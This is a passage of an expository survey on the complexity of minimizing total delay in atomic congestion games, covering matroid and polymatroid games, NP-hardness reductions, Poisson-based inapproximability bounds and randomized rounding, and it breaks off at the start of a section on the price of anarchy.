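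For spanning trees, the resources are the edges of a connected graph, and a set of edges is independent if it contains no cycle. Each edge of a cycle-free set reduces the number of separate pieces by one. If a cycle-free set I has more edges than a cycle-free set J, it therefore leaves fewer pieces, so some edge of I must join two pieces of J. Adding this edge to J creates no cycle, so the exchange rule holds. The bases are the spanning trees, and the rank is V − 1 for a graph with V nodes.

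For a job that needs one machine from a permitted list, the independent sets are the empty set and each permitted machine by itself, so the rank is 1. Papers often call games in which every player has this form singleton congestion games.

Routes through a network are generally not the bases of a matroid. Bases must all have the same size, but in the four-player network, s-u-t has two arcs and s-u-v-t has three. Routes of equal length can also violate the exchange property, since replacing one arc of s-u-t by an arc of s-v-t never produces a route.

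If each resource has a fixed weight, a greedy algorithm finds a minimum-weight basis by repeatedly adding the lightest resource that keeps the set independent.

**Claim.** The j-th resource that the greedy algorithm adds costs no more than the j-th cheapest resource of any other basis.

**Proof.** Suppose the j-th cheapest resource of some basis costs less than the greedy algorithm's j-th choice. Compare the j cheapest resources of that basis with the first j − 1 greedy choices. By the exchange rule, one of the j resources could have joined the greedy choices. It costs less than the resource that the algorithm added next, but the algorithm always adds the cheapest one available, which is a contradiction. ∎

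### Adding up different matroids

For a set U of resources, let rᵢ(U) be the largest number of resources in U that one strategy of player i can contain. If z(U) is the sum of the loads on U, every state satisfies

z(U) ≤ r₁(U) + r₂(U) + … + r_N(U) for every set U,

with equality when U contains all the resources. For jobs with permitted lists, rᵢ(U) is 1 if job i can run on some machine in U, and 0 otherwise. The inequality then limits the load on any group of machines to the number of jobs that can use at least one of them.

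Rank functions are submodular, meaning a resource adds at most as much to the rank of a large set as to the rank of a smaller set inside it. In a triangle, a second edge raises the rank from 1 to 2, but a third edge adds nothing because it closes a cycle. The nonnegative vectors that satisfy such inequalities form an integer polymatroid if the right-hand side is submodular, has integer values, never falls as U grows and is zero for the empty set. A sum of functions with these four properties also has them, so the summed constraints define an integer polymatroid even if the players' matroids have nothing in common.

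Del Pia and colleagues use the theorem that every whole-number point of this polymatroid is a sum of independent sets, one per player. If the total load equals the sum of the ranks, each set must be a basis. As with totally unimodular constraints, we can split off one player at a time. Player 1's strategy s must satisfy s(U) ≤ r₁(U), and the remaining loads z − s must satisfy the summed constraints of the other players. These conditions define the intersection of two polymatroid-like systems. Edmonds proved that such an intersection has whole-number vertices, so a valid strategy for player 1 exists.

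### The greedy rule for loads

When delays are weakly convex, a greedy algorithm finds the optimal loads. It starts with zero load on every resource. At each step, it adds one unit to the resource with the lowest marginal total delay m(x + 1) among those whose load can rise by one without violating a constraint. It stops when no load can rise.

The proof of optimality again gives each resource N slots, with weights m(1), …, m(N). A set of slots is independent if we can divide it among the players so that each player gets slots on different resources, and those resources are independent in that player's matroid. By Edmonds's matroid union theorem, these sets of slots also form a matroid, so the greedy algorithm finds a minimum-weight basis. Since m never decreases, the algorithm can fill each resource's slots in order, so the weights of the filled slots add up to the total delay.

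Suppose two players each build a spanning tree of a triangle with edges a, b and c, and every edge has delay i when i players use it. The marginal total delay of an edge is 1 for the first player and 3 for the second. Each tree has two edges, so the loads must add up to 4, and no edge can have a load above 2.

| Step | Price of the next unit on a, b, c | Unit added | Loads on a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
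| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | a, at 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 1 | b, at 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 1 | c, at 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3 | a, at 3 | 2, 1, 1 |

The total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6. The loads split into the trees {a, b} and {a, c}, and each player's delay is 2 + 1 = 3. If both players had chosen the same tree, the total would have been 8.

Now suppose player 2 may not use edge c, so its only tree is {a, b}. The load on c can be at most 1, so the unit that adds 3 to the total delay must go on a or b. The loads 2, 1, 1 are still optimal, but now the only way to split them is to give {a, b} to player 2 and {a, c} to player 1.

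With n resources there are 2ⁿ − 1 constraints, too many to check at every step. An implementation can instead keep a tentative division of the units among the players and look for a chain of exchanges that allows the next unit to be added. Suppose job 1 can run on machine A or B, and job 2 on B or C. The delay is always 10 on A and 5 on C. On B it is 1 for a single job and 10.5 for each of two jobs, so B's marginal total delays are 1 and 20.

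The greedy rule first adds a unit to B, which we tentatively give to job 2. The next smallest increase in total delay is 5, from adding a unit to C, but job 1 cannot use C. We move job 2 to C and give job 1 the place on B, for a total delay of 6. If job 2 had stayed on B, job 1 would have had to use A, for a total of 11, or share B, for a total of 21. Moving job 2 to make room for job 1 serves the same purpose as cancelling flow on an arc.

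### From spanning trees to polymatroids

In 1999, Werneck and colleagues studied the spanning-tree case, where the goal is to find k spanning trees of minimum total weight and an edge's weight increases if several trees use it. Their exact algorithm's running time grows with the square of k. They also tested two heuristics whose running time is proportional to k. These were much faster in practice, and their solutions were within about 1% of the optimum for small k and much closer for large k.

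This becomes an older problem if we replace each edge by k parallel copies with prices m(1), …, m(k) and look for the cheapest k trees that share no copy. A tree cannot contain two copies of the same edge, because they would form a cycle. Roskind and Tarjan solved the problem of edge-disjoint trees in 1985, in *A Note on Finding Minimum-Cost Edge-Disjoint Spanning Trees*, with an implementation of the matroid greedy algorithm. On a graph with V nodes and E edges, and therefore kE copies, their method takes on the order of kE·log(kE) + k²V² steps.

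Ackermann and colleagues extended the result from spanning trees to all matroid games in the 2008 journal version of their report. Del Pia and colleagues then treated polymatroid games, where a player can use a resource several times. For example, a company might distribute a batch of jobs over several servers. If it places xᵣ jobs on server r, they contribute xᵣ times the server's delay to its total, so the total for all companies is still the sum of load times delay over all servers.

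For example, suppose one company has three jobs for servers A and B, another has two jobs for B and C, and a server with i jobs has delay i. The greedy rule adds three units of load that each raise the total delay by 1 and two that each raise it by 3, for a total of 9. If the loads on A, B and C are 2, 2 and 1, the first company can put two jobs on A and one on B, and the second can put one job each on B and C. Their total delays are then 6 and 3.

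One can also reduce a polymatroid game to a matroid game by making a separate copy of a resource for each time a player may use it. Del Pia and colleagues reject this method because the number of copies can be exponential in the length of the input. The same can happen with arc copies in a network whose delays are given as formulas.

The objection does not apply when delays are given as tables, because the tables are already about as long as the list of copies. When delays are given by formulas, a greedy rule that adds single units is also exponentially slow. Del Pia and colleagues describe their algorithm as strongly polynomial, but this cannot be true for all delays given by formulas, because Hochbaum's lower bound for polynomial delays applies even to one player who distributes units over parallel links.

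Faster methods place many units at once. Kleer and Schäfer cite work by Fujishige and Groenevelt on minimising convex costs over polymatroids. The decomposition method in that work first ignores every constraint except the required total. If the resulting loads violate other constraints, the method finds the set of resources with the largest excess and fixes the set's total load at its limit. It then solves separate problems for this set and for the remaining resources. The number of problems depends on the number of resources but not on the loads.

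### Improving moves

Players in a matroid game also reach an equilibrium quickly on their own. With N players, n resources and matroids of rank at most k, Ackermann and colleagues prove that they need at most N²·n·k best responses, each of which lowers the mover's delay. The proof sorts all N·n delay values and replaces each with its position in the list. When a player switches to a best response, we can pair each new resource with an abandoned one so that swapping the abandoned one back in for its partner gives another valid strategy. The new resource in each pair has at most the delay of the old one, since otherwise the player would have done better to keep the old one, and in at least one pair its delay is strictly lower.

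The positions in the list therefore also fall, so Rosenthal's potential, computed with positions instead of delays, drops by at least 1. This potential has at most N·k terms, each at most N·n, which gives the bound. The argument depends only on the order of the delays, so it also holds for delays that decrease with load.

Ackermann and colleagues also show that fast convergence requires matroids. If a player's strategies are not the bases of a matroid, even after we remove those never worth choosing, one can build games from such players that have exponentially long sequences of best responses. Even a small deviation from matroid structure can make an equilibrium hard to find. In overlay networks, players build spanning trees from virtual links, each of which is a fixed path through a physical network. The trees are the bases of a matroid over the virtual links but not over the physical links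 that the players share. Finding an equilibrium is then PLS-complete, meaning as hard as any search for a local optimum in which each improving step is easy to compute.

A planner who runs the same process with the prices m will reach a local minimum of the total delay after at most N²·n·k moves, but this state may not be optimal. In the example with three machines, suppose job 1 starts on A and job 2 on B. The total delay is 11. Moving job 1 to B raises it to 21, and moving job 2 to C raises it to 15, so no single move helps. Reaching the optimum of 6 requires moving both jobs. Kleer and Schäfer describe a local search for matroid games that reaches a global minimum of the potential in polynomially many steps, but it defines neighbouring states differently.

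The gap can become very large when jobs differ in size. Li and Ma (2026), in *The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games*, study jobs that can each use only certain servers, where the cost of a server is proportional to the number of jobs on it times their total workload. Each job's individual cost is the amount it adds to the total cost, so the equilibria are again the local minima. If the largest workload is κ times the smallest and there are at most M shared servers, the worst local minimum can exceed the optimum by a factor that grows as κ^(1 − 1/2^M). With two shared servers the exponent is 3/4, so a ratio of 10,000 between workloads can produce a gap of 1,000, up to a constant factor.

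### What is NP-hard about choosing a single resource?

In a review of work on minimising total delay, Paccagnan and Gairing credit Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games*, with proving that the problem is NP-hard when each player picks a single resource and delays are affine. This seems to contradict the greedy algorithm, which finds the optimum of these games in polynomial time because they are matroid games with weakly convex delays.

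Castiglioni and colleagues prove that it is hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with the least expected total delay. In such an equilibrium, a mediator, such as a navigation app, draws a state at random from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player which strategy to use. Before hearing the recommendation, each player decides whether to follow it or to commit to a fixed strategy. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player expects a lower delay from a fixed strategy.

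The game with two players and two parallel edges of delay 2i and 5 shows the difference. Its minimum total delay is 7, with one player on each edge. Suppose the mediator tosses a coin to decide which player takes which edge. A player who follows the advice expects a delay of (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. A player who always takes the edge with delay 2i shares it half the time and expects a delay of (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the players will not follow the advice. The only coarse correlated equilibrium of this game sends both players to the edge with delay 2i, for a total delay of 8.

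Castiglioni and colleagues say in a footnote that solving a minimum-cost flow problem gives the state with the least total delay in polynomial time, even when the players' lists differ. The sentence in Paccagnan and Gairing's review therefore attributes the hardness to the wrong problem.

The hardness proof depends on the players' incentives. It starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause in a list. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its three literals is true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. In the game, each literal has its own resource, and each variable has a player who can use the resource for the variable, the resource for its negation, or a common resource T. A huge number Z of other players can use only T, where the delay equals the load.

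A variable's player has a delay of Z + 1 when alone on a literal's resource and very slightly more when sharing it. Always choosing T would also give a delay of Z + 1 if no other variable's player were there, so a player who often shares would prefer T. But each additional player on T raises the total delay by about 2Z, so in an equilibrium with low enough total delay, these players almost never use T. They must therefore nearly always be alone on a literal's resource.

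Each clause has three players, who can use only the resources of its literals. We call a literal true if no variable's player occupies its resource, and the clause's players need at least one true literal. An equilibrium of sufficiently low cost therefore exists exactly when some truth assignment satisfies all the clauses. A planner who could assign resources could make players share them at almost no cost, so a low-cost state would exist whether or not the clauses could be satisfied.

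The problem becomes easy again if all players have the same strategy set. Castiglioni and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the mediator's problem in symmetric networks with affine delays, even if the delays depend on random events such as roadworks that only the mediator can observe.

### Spanning trees and Hamiltonian cycles

The greedy rule needs weakly convex delays, but in some applications delays first fall and then rise. Ackermann and colleagues consider players who share the cost of activating a link, so each pays less as more join, until the link becomes overloaded. They prove that finding the optimum is NP-hard in spanning-tree games with such delays.

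The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a cycle that visits every node exactly once. Given a connected graph with N nodes, where N is at least 3, N players each build a spanning tree, and every edge has delay (i − N + 1)² at load i. Any other even power also works. The delay is zero at a load of N − 1 and positive at every other load, so the total delay is zero exactly when every edge has a load of 0 or N − 1.

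If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, each player takes all but one of the cycle's edges, and each leaves out a different edge. Every edge of the cycle then has a load of N − 1, and the total delay is zero.

Conversely, suppose some state has a total delay of zero. The N trees have N − 1 edges each, so the loads add up to N(N − 1), and exactly N edges are in use. These edges connect all N nodes, so they form a spanning tree plus one more edge and contain exactly one cycle. If the cycle missed some node, there would be a node with only one edge in use. Every player's tree would need that edge, so its load would be N instead of N − 1. The cycle therefore visits every node.

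In the triangle with three players, the delay on an edge is 1, 0 or 1 when one, two or three players use it. The optimal total delay is zero, which the players reach when each leaves out a different edge. The marginal total delays are 1, −1 and 3. The drop from 1 to −1 violates weak convexity, and it occurs because a second user removes the first user's delay.

Deciding whether the minimum total delay is zero is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total delay within any finite factor of the optimum unless P = NP. Ackermann and colleagues also note that a state with zero delay is an equilibrium, since delays are nonnegative and no player can do better than zero. Finding the equilibrium with the least total delay is therefore also NP-hard, although the players can reach some equilibrium after polynomially many best responses.

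## What becomes hard when an assumption is dropped

The efficient algorithms for networks, totally unimodular constraints and matroids all assume weakly convex delays, and each also restricts the strategy sets. If we drop either assumption, finding a socially optimal state can become NP-hard. Most of the hardness proofs come from Meyers and Schulz, who reduce well-known hard problems to small congestion games.

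### Step delays in a network

Suppose that all players start at the same node and that delays never decrease but need not be weakly convex. The hardness of this case comes from 3-Partition, the problem of deciding whether 3q given whole numbers that add up to qB, each strictly between B/4 and B/2, can be split into q groups that each add up to B. Because of these bounds, every such group contains exactly three numbers.

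Call the numbers z₁, z₂, and so on. The network has an origin s, a node sᵢ for each number, a node Dⱼ for each group, and a node aᵢⱼ for each pair of a number and a group. It has three kinds of arcs:

- s→sᵢ has no delay for up to zᵢ + q players and a huge delay M for more;
- sᵢ→aᵢⱼ has delay 0 for one player and delay 1 for two or more;
- aᵢⱼ→Dⱼ never has any delay.

One player has to reach each aᵢⱼ, and B players have to reach each Dⱼ. The total, 3q² + qB, equals the capacity of the arcs out of s, so if no player incurs the delay M, zᵢ + q players pass through each sᵢ. One of them stops at each of the q nodes aᵢⱼ, and the other zᵢ continue to the groups.

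The total delay depends on whether these zᵢ players stay together. If they spread over k of the q arcs out of sᵢ, they share each of those arcs with the player who stops there, so zᵢ + k players have a delay of 1. This delay is smallest when k = 1. Summed over all i, the total delay is at least qB + 3q, with equality only if, for each i, all zᵢ players go to the same group. Every group receives exactly B players, so a state with total delay qB + 3q gives a solution of 3-Partition, and every solution gives such a state.

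When q = 2 and B = 13, the numbers 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 split into two groups of 4, 4, 5, and the game with its 38 players has a minimum total delay of 26 + 6 = 32. The numbers 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6 can't be split into two groups that each add up to 13, because any three add up to 12 or 14. The players of one 4 then have to separate, with three going to one group and one to the other, and the minimum rises to 33.

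The marginal total delays on sᵢ→aᵢⱼ are 0, 2, 1, 1, and so on. The second player adds one more than each later player, and this extra unit of delay, added only once per arc, keeps the players of one number together. These arcs are the only essential violation of weak convexity, because we can replace the capacity steps on the arcs out of s by weakly convex delays without changing the optimum.

The game has one player for each unit of every number in the 3-Partition instance, so the reduction takes polynomial time only if the numbers are bounded by a polynomial in the size of the instance. 3-Partition is strongly NP-hard, so it remains NP-hard under this restriction.

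To have all players travel from s to the same destination, we add a node t, arcs aᵢⱼ→t with delay 0 for one player and 1 for more, and arcs Dⱼ→t with delay 0 for up to B players and M for more. At most qB players can pass through the groups, so at least 3q² must use the 3q² arcs from the nodes aᵢⱼ to t, and they avoid delay there only if each arc carries one player. The minimum is again qB + 3q exactly when 3-Partition has a solution. Finding a socially optimal state of this game is therefore NP-hard, although computing a minimum-cost flow gives an equilibrium efficiently.

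### Easy games without weak convexity

Del Pia and colleagues cite this result when they remark that weak convexity is "necessary" in their theorem on totally unimodular games. It is necessary in the sense that, unless P = NP, the theorem is false without it, but some games with delays that are not weakly convex are still easy.

One example is a set of parallel links with identical players. Let Cₖ(n) be the least total delay of n players on the first k links. If x of them use link k, the others should use the earlier links as well as possible, so

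Cₖ(n) = minimum over x = 0, …, n of Cₖ₋₁(n − x) + x·dₖ(x).

Filling in these values link by link is dynamic programming. It takes about K·N² steps for K links and N players, whatever the delays are.

The earlier link A has delays 0, 1 and 1, and link B has a constant delay of 1.5. The least total delays on these two links for zero to three players are 0, 0, 1.5 and 3. A third link, C, has delays 2, 1/2 and 1, which fall and then rise. With three players in all, putting zero, one, two or three on C and the rest optimally on A and B gives totals of 3, 3.5, 1 and 3, so the optimum is two players on C and one on A. Meyers and Schulz mention a related 2005 result by Ieong and colleagues, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best equilibrium on parallel links with arbitrary delays.

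Symmetric games are also easy if delays never increase with load. In any state, if everyone switches to the strategy of a player with the smallest delay, none of that strategy's resources loses a user, so its delay does not rise and nobody ends up worse off. Some optimal state therefore has all players on one strategy. We can find this strategy by giving each resource weight d(N) and choosing the strategy with the smallest total weight, which in a network is a shortest path. The delay 1/i never increases with load, but it is not weakly convex because its marginal total delays 1, 0, 0 decrease.

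Both methods depend on the players being interchangeable. Suppose an arc used by i players has delay c/i, so its total delay is c whenever anyone uses it. If the players all start at s but have different destinations, the optimum is the set of arcs with the smallest total delay that connects s to every destination. Finding it is the directed Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard. If instead each player chooses one resource from a personal list, and a resource used by i players has delay 1/i, the total delay is the number of resources in use. Minimising it is the set cover problem, which is also NP-hard. So when delays can fall with use, the problem is NP-hard even if the players share an origin or their strategies have a matroid structure.

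The problem becomes harder still when delays can drop suddenly. In another reduction from 3-Partition, Meyers and Schulz use arcs whose delay is M below a threshold load and 0 from there on. The players representing a number have to travel together to reach the threshold, and the minimum total delay is zero exactly when the numbers can be split into groups that each sum to B.

Finding a social optimum on parallel links also becomes hard if players can have different delay functions for the same link. Chakrabarty and colleagues proved in 2005 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum total delay in this model within any finite factor.

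### Different origins and destinations

We now assume weakly convex delays again, but each player has their own origin and destination. The arc-disjoint paths problem is to decide, given a directed network and a list of node pairs, whether we can connect every pair by a path so that no two paths share an arc.

Meyers and Schulz turn each source-sink pair into a player and give every arc a delay of x − 1 when x players use it. The arc then contributes x(x − 1) to the total delay, which is 0 for at most one player and at least 2 otherwise. The minimum total delay is therefore zero exactly when arc-disjoint paths exist. Each arc's marginal total delays are 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which increase, so the delay functions are weakly convex.

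When players have different endpoints, the optimum is hard to find even for two players, because the arc-disjoint paths problem is NP-hard even for two pairs of endpoints. Every nondecreasing delay function is weakly convex for two players, so the difficulty must come from the different endpoints.

Del Pia and colleagues prove that computing a social optimum with weakly convex delays is also NP-hard outside network games, for the matching, edge cover, vertex cover and stable set games when each player has a different part of the bipartite graph.

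Restricting the problem to simpler networks mostly does not make it easy. *The Complexity of Optimizing Atomic Congestion* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2023) proves NP-hardness for networks in which removing three hub nodes leaves only separate pieces of at most 13 nodes each. In this proof, each arc has zero delay for one player and infinite delay for more. The question is only whether the total delay can be zero, so a delay of i − 1 for i players works equally well, and the result carries over to finite, weakly convex delays. The paper also proves hardness for networks with only two hubs, but that proof uses the decreasing delay 1/i on some arcs.

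The same paper has an efficient algorithm for another kind of simple network, where each arc has room for at most c players and cutting a few arcs at a time splits the network into small parts. At most ck players can cross a cut of k arcs, so dynamic programming can work through all the ways of crossing. Removing a hub gives no such limit, because any number of arcs can meet there. The algorithm accepts arbitrary delays and suits networks such as a tree with a few extra links. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the network, multiplied by a factor that can grow very fast with c and the number of arcs in the cuts.

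### An explicit list of strategies

The problem remains hard even if the input lists every strategy and all players share the list. The proof starts from 3-dimensional matching. In that problem, we are given three sets X, Y and Z of q elements each, and a list of triples with one element from each set, and we have to decide whether q of the triples cover every element exactly once.

Let the 3q elements be resources, each with delay i − 1 when i players use it, let the triples be the strategies, and let there be q players. The total delay is zero exactly when no two players' triples share an element. Deciding whether the minimum is zero is NP-hard, even though the game is symmetric, its delays are weakly convex and each strategy has only three resources. If the strategies were pairs instead of triples, the matching method of Bilò and colleagues would find the optimum.

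A small example connects this to the integer decomposition property. Let q = 2 and let the list contain the four triples

x₁y₁z₁, x₁y₂z₂, x₂y₁z₂, x₂y₂z₁.

Any two of the four triples share exactly one element. Two players with different triples therefore each have a delay of 1, and the minimum total delay is 2. A load of 1 on every element would cause no delay. No state produces this load vector, but it is half the sum of the four triples, so linear constraints cannot exclude it, as in the earlier game with pairs of resources.

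### Telling zero from a positive number

The table collects the cases with nonnegative, nondecreasing delays.

| Strategy sets | Weakly convex delays | Arbitrary nondecreasing delays |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel links open to all players | polynomial | polynomial |
| Network, same origin and destination | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Network, same origin only | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Totally unimodular constraints, same for all players | polynomial | NP-hard |
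| Network, different origins and destinations | no finite approximation | no finite approximation |
| Explicit list, same for all players | no finite approximation | no finite approximation |
| Explicit lists, different for each player | no finite approximation | no finite approximation |

"No finite approximation" means that it is NP-hard to decide whether the minimum total delay is zero, which rules out an α-approximation algorithm for every finite α unless P = NP. Meyers and Schulz add that allowing a fixed extra amount doesn't help. If an algorithm guaranteed a total delay of at most α times the minimum plus 1,000, we could multiply all delays by 1,000 before running it. In the arc-disjoint paths game, every positive total would then be at least 2,000, so the algorithm would still have to find a state with no delay if one exists.

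The entries that read "NP-hard" are weaker, because they don't rule out every approximation. In the 3-Partition example, the totals to distinguish were 32 and 33, and an algorithm that is off by 5% could confuse them. In a network with a common origin, an optimum of zero is easy to recognise. We give each arc a capacity equal to the largest load at which its delay is still zero, and check whether all the players fit. Meyers and Schulz leave open how well one can approximate the minimum in these cases.

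The argument about zero is also sensitive to small changes in the delays. Adding 1 to every delay in the 3-dimensional matching game changes i − 1 to i. The minimum total delay is then 3q if the q triples exist and at least 3q + 2 if they don't. For q = 1,000, the proof only separates 3,000 from 3,002, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm with an error of 1%. Most real resources take some time even when they are empty, so the case of positive delays matters in practice.

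### Positive delays and the Poisson factor

Paccagnan and Gairing settle this case for general congestion games. Let all resources have the same delay function d, which is positive, nondecreasing and weakly convex. They prove that it is NP-hard to approximate the minimum total delay within any factor smaller than

ρ = supremum over x = 1, 2, 3, … of E[P·d(P)] / (x·d(x)).

Here P is a Poisson random variable with mean x, which equals k with probability e⁻ˣxᵏ/k!, and E is the average over P. P describes the number of users of a resource when very many players each use it independently with a small probability, x of them on average. The denominator is the total delay of exactly x users. The numerator is the average total delay when the number of users is P, with 0·d(0) counted as 0.

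For d(i) = i, the numerator is E[P²]. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean, so E[P²] = x² + x, and

(x² + x) / x² = 1 + 1/x.

This is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of 1.99 for all games with this delay.

For d(i) = i², we have E[P³] = x³ + 3x² + x. Its ratio to x³ is 1 + 3/x + 1/x², which is 5 at x = 1. In general, the factor for d(i) = iᵖ is the (p + 1)th Bell number, the number of ways to divide p + 1 objects into groups. For p = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the factors are 2, 5, 15 and 52. Among all polynomials of degree at most p with nonnegative coefficients, iᵖ has the largest factor.

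A constant term in the delay reduces the factor. For a delay of αi + β with positive α and nonnegative β, the ratio is 1 + α/(αx + β), so the factor is 1 + α/(α + β). If an empty road takes 9 minutes and each car adds one minute, the factor is 1.1.

The road-traffic formula αi⁴ + β behaves similarly, except that the worst load can be larger than 1. If α/β is 10⁻⁴, the factor is about 1.69, and the ratio reaches it at a load of 12. If α/β is 10⁻¹², the factor is about 1.006. Paccagnan and Gairing note that α is much smaller than β in the standard road-traffic test networks, so the factor is close to 1.

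### Where the Poisson distribution comes from

The distribution comes from a construction in which players who fail to coordinate overlap as if they had chosen at random, although nothing in these games is random.

Suppose a game has two players and four resources, and each resource has delay i when i players use it. Player 1 chooses between {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and player 2 between {3, 4} and {2, 4}. If both take their first option or both take their second, every resource has one user and the total delay is 4. If they take different options, one resource has two users and another has none, so the total delay is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, which is 3/2 times as large.

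Larger versions have h players and many more resources. Each option belongs to a row, and the h options in a row, one for each player, cover every resource exactly once. If the players all choose from different rows, their options overlap much like independent random sets that each contain a fraction 1/h of the resources. The number of users X of a resource then has roughly a binomial distribution with h trials and success probability 1/h. The average total delay per resource is

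E[X²] = variance + mean² = (1 − 1/h) + 1 = 2 − 1/h,

compared with 1 when all players choose from the same row. For h = 2, 3, 4 this gives 3/2, 5/3 and 7/4, and it approaches 2 as the binomial distribution approaches the Poisson distribution with mean 1. To get a mean of x, one makes the options x times as large, so that each row covers every resource x times.

A single group of players could easily agree on a row. The problem becomes hard when each player belongs to many groups and makes one decision that determines their row in all of them. The label cover problem has this structure. Its input is a graph with left and right vertices. We choose a label for each left vertex, and every edge translates the label of its left end into a row for its right end.

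The proof uses a theorem that goes back to Feige (1998). It is NP-hard to distinguish between two kinds of input:

- some labelling makes all the neighbours of every right vertex agree on a row;
- under every labelling, for all but a tiny fraction of the right vertices, no two neighbours agree.

Paccagnan and Gairing make each left vertex a player and give each right vertex its own copy of the resources. If a resource used by i players has delay i, the minimum total delay per resource is 1 for the first kind of input and almost 2 for the second. An algorithm that approximates the minimum within a factor of 1.99 could therefore distinguish the two kinds of input.

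The games in this proof list each player's strategies explicitly, and the lists differ between players. Paccagnan and Gairing leave open whether the same lower bound holds for network games. The bound is tight for general games, because they also give a polynomial-time, toll-based algorithm with a guarantee arbitrarily close to ρ.

How can the factor be 2 if the earlier proofs rule out every finite factor? The earlier proofs use the delay i − 1, which is zero for a single user, whereas the theorem about ρ fixes a positive delay function in advance. The delay d(i) = i − 1 + ε, with a small positive ε, lies between the two cases. Its ratio is

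(x² + εx) / (x² − (1 − ε)x) = 1 + 1/(x − 1 + ε),

which at x = 1 equals 1 + 1/ε. For ε = 1 the delay is i and the factor is 2. For ε = 0.01 it is 101, and it grows without limit as the delay approaches i − 1. If the designer of a hard example may pick any weakly convex delay, no finite factor is safe.

The factor can also be infinite for a single positive function. With d(i) = eⁱ, the ratio at load x is e^(1 + (e − 2)x), which grows without limit as x increases.

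### Choosing routes at random

Before the toll-based algorithm, the best general guarantee came from Makarychev and Sviridenko (2014), in *Solving Optimization Problems with Diseconomies of Scale via Decoupling*. They study problems where the cost of a resource, such as the energy a processor or network link consumes, grows faster than its use. For a congestion game, this cost is f(x) = x·d(x).

The method first solves an easier problem that allows fractional solutions, then rounds the result. The obvious easier problem lets each player split over several routes, but its optimum can be far below the true minimum. Suppose a single player can take any of n separate one-arc routes, each with delay i when i players use it. Sending 1/n of the player along each route costs n·(1/n)² = 1/n, whereas the true minimum is 1.

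Makarychev and Sviridenko instead use a linear programme with a variable for each pair of a resource and a set of players. The variable gives the share of the time that exactly this set uses the resource. A resource that one player uses for 1/n of the time costs 1/n, so the n routes together cost 1, which is the correct total. The programme has exponentially many variables, but one can still solve it in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

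Each player then picks a route at random, independently of the others, with probabilities given by the fractional solution. Up to an arbitrarily small error, the expected total delay is at most A times the minimum, where

A = supremum over t > 0 of E[f(tP)] / f(t)

and P is a Poisson variable with mean 1. For d(i) = iᵖ, this is E[P^(p+1)], the same Bell number as in the hardness result.

Assigning N jobs to N identical machines, where each job on a machine with i jobs has delay i, illustrates the loss. The minimum total delay is N, with one job on each machine. The linear programme also has an optimal solution in which every job spends 1/N of the time on every machine and no two jobs share a machine at the same time. If each job is instead assigned to a machine independently and uniformly at random, some machines can get several jobs while others get none. The expected total delay is then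 N·(2 − 1/N) = 2N − 1, almost twice the minimum. This game is easy to solve exactly, but for games with these delays in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor better than 2 unless P = NP.

A and ρ differ for other delays. For d(i) = i + 1, ρ is 3/2. Since f(t) = t² + t, the ratio in the definition of A is (2t + 1)/(t + 1), which approaches 2 for large t. Paccagnan and Gairing prove that ρ is never larger than A. This is because A uses t times a Poisson variable with mean 1, which has variance t², while ρ uses a Poisson variable with mean x, which has variance x. The larger variance corresponds to players of size t, who each add t units of load at once. The rounding method allows players of different sizes, so its guarantee has to cover them.

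### When players use an arc at different times

In an ordinary network game, two players who use the same arc delay each other even if one would pass it an hour after the other. *Dynamic network congestion games* (Bertrand, Markey and colleagues, 2020) studies a model in which every player traverses one arc per step and the delay on an arc depends only on how many players use it in that step. In one example, two players reach the last arc one step apart and each have a delay of 4, instead of the 8 they would each have if they arrived together. Going round a cycle to let others pass can even be beneficial.

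Finding the least total delay in this model is NP-hard, even if all players have the same origin and destination. It can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time.

The hardness has little to do with timing, however. The proof adapts the 3-Partition reduction, and in its network all routes reach a given arc at the same time step, so players who share an arc always use it simultaneously. The delay that keeps groups together is again a step function, equal to 2 for one player and 4 for two or more. Its marginal total delays are 2, 6, 4, 4, and the drop from 6 to 4 violates weak convexity. The reduction starts from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two halves with equal sums, which is hard only if the numbers have many digits, so the proof depends on giving the number of players in binary.

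For weakly convex delays given as tables, minimum-cost flow can still compute a socially optimal state. We copy every node for each step and let each arc lead from one step to the next, so the same arc at steps 3 and 4 counts as two different resources. Bertrand and colleagues show that in some optimal state all players arrive within N·V steps, where V is the number of nodes, so the enlarged network has polynomial size.

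Goeminne, Markey and Sankur (2022), in *Non-Blind Strategies in Timed Network Congestion Games*, let arcs open only at certain times. Waiting at a node adds to a player's delay at a rate that rises with the number of players there. When the number of players is again written in binary, their algorithm for computing the least total delay needs polynomial memory if all players have the same origin and destination, and exponential memory if they don't.

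## How bad the worst equilibrium can be

Even if we compute the optimum, players who choose for themselves reach an equilibrium whose total delay can be well above the minimum.

### Two ratios

The price of anarchy of a game is the total delay of its worst equilibrium divided by that of a socially optimal state. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Kleer and Schäfer credit the price of anarchy to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou and the price of stability to Anshelevich and colleagues. For a class of games, each price is the least upper bound of its ratio over all games in the class. Both ratios require the minimum total delay to be positive, and the results below also assume nonnegative delays.

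In the four-player network, no equilibrium has two players on the same outer route. If two players took s-u-t, at most two would use v→t. One player on s-u-t could then switch from the arc u→t, with delay 4, to the middle link and v→t, with a delay of at most 3. Conversely, every state with at most one player on each outer route is an equilibrium.

| Players on s-u-t | Players on s-v-t | Players on s-u-v-t | Total delay |
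|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
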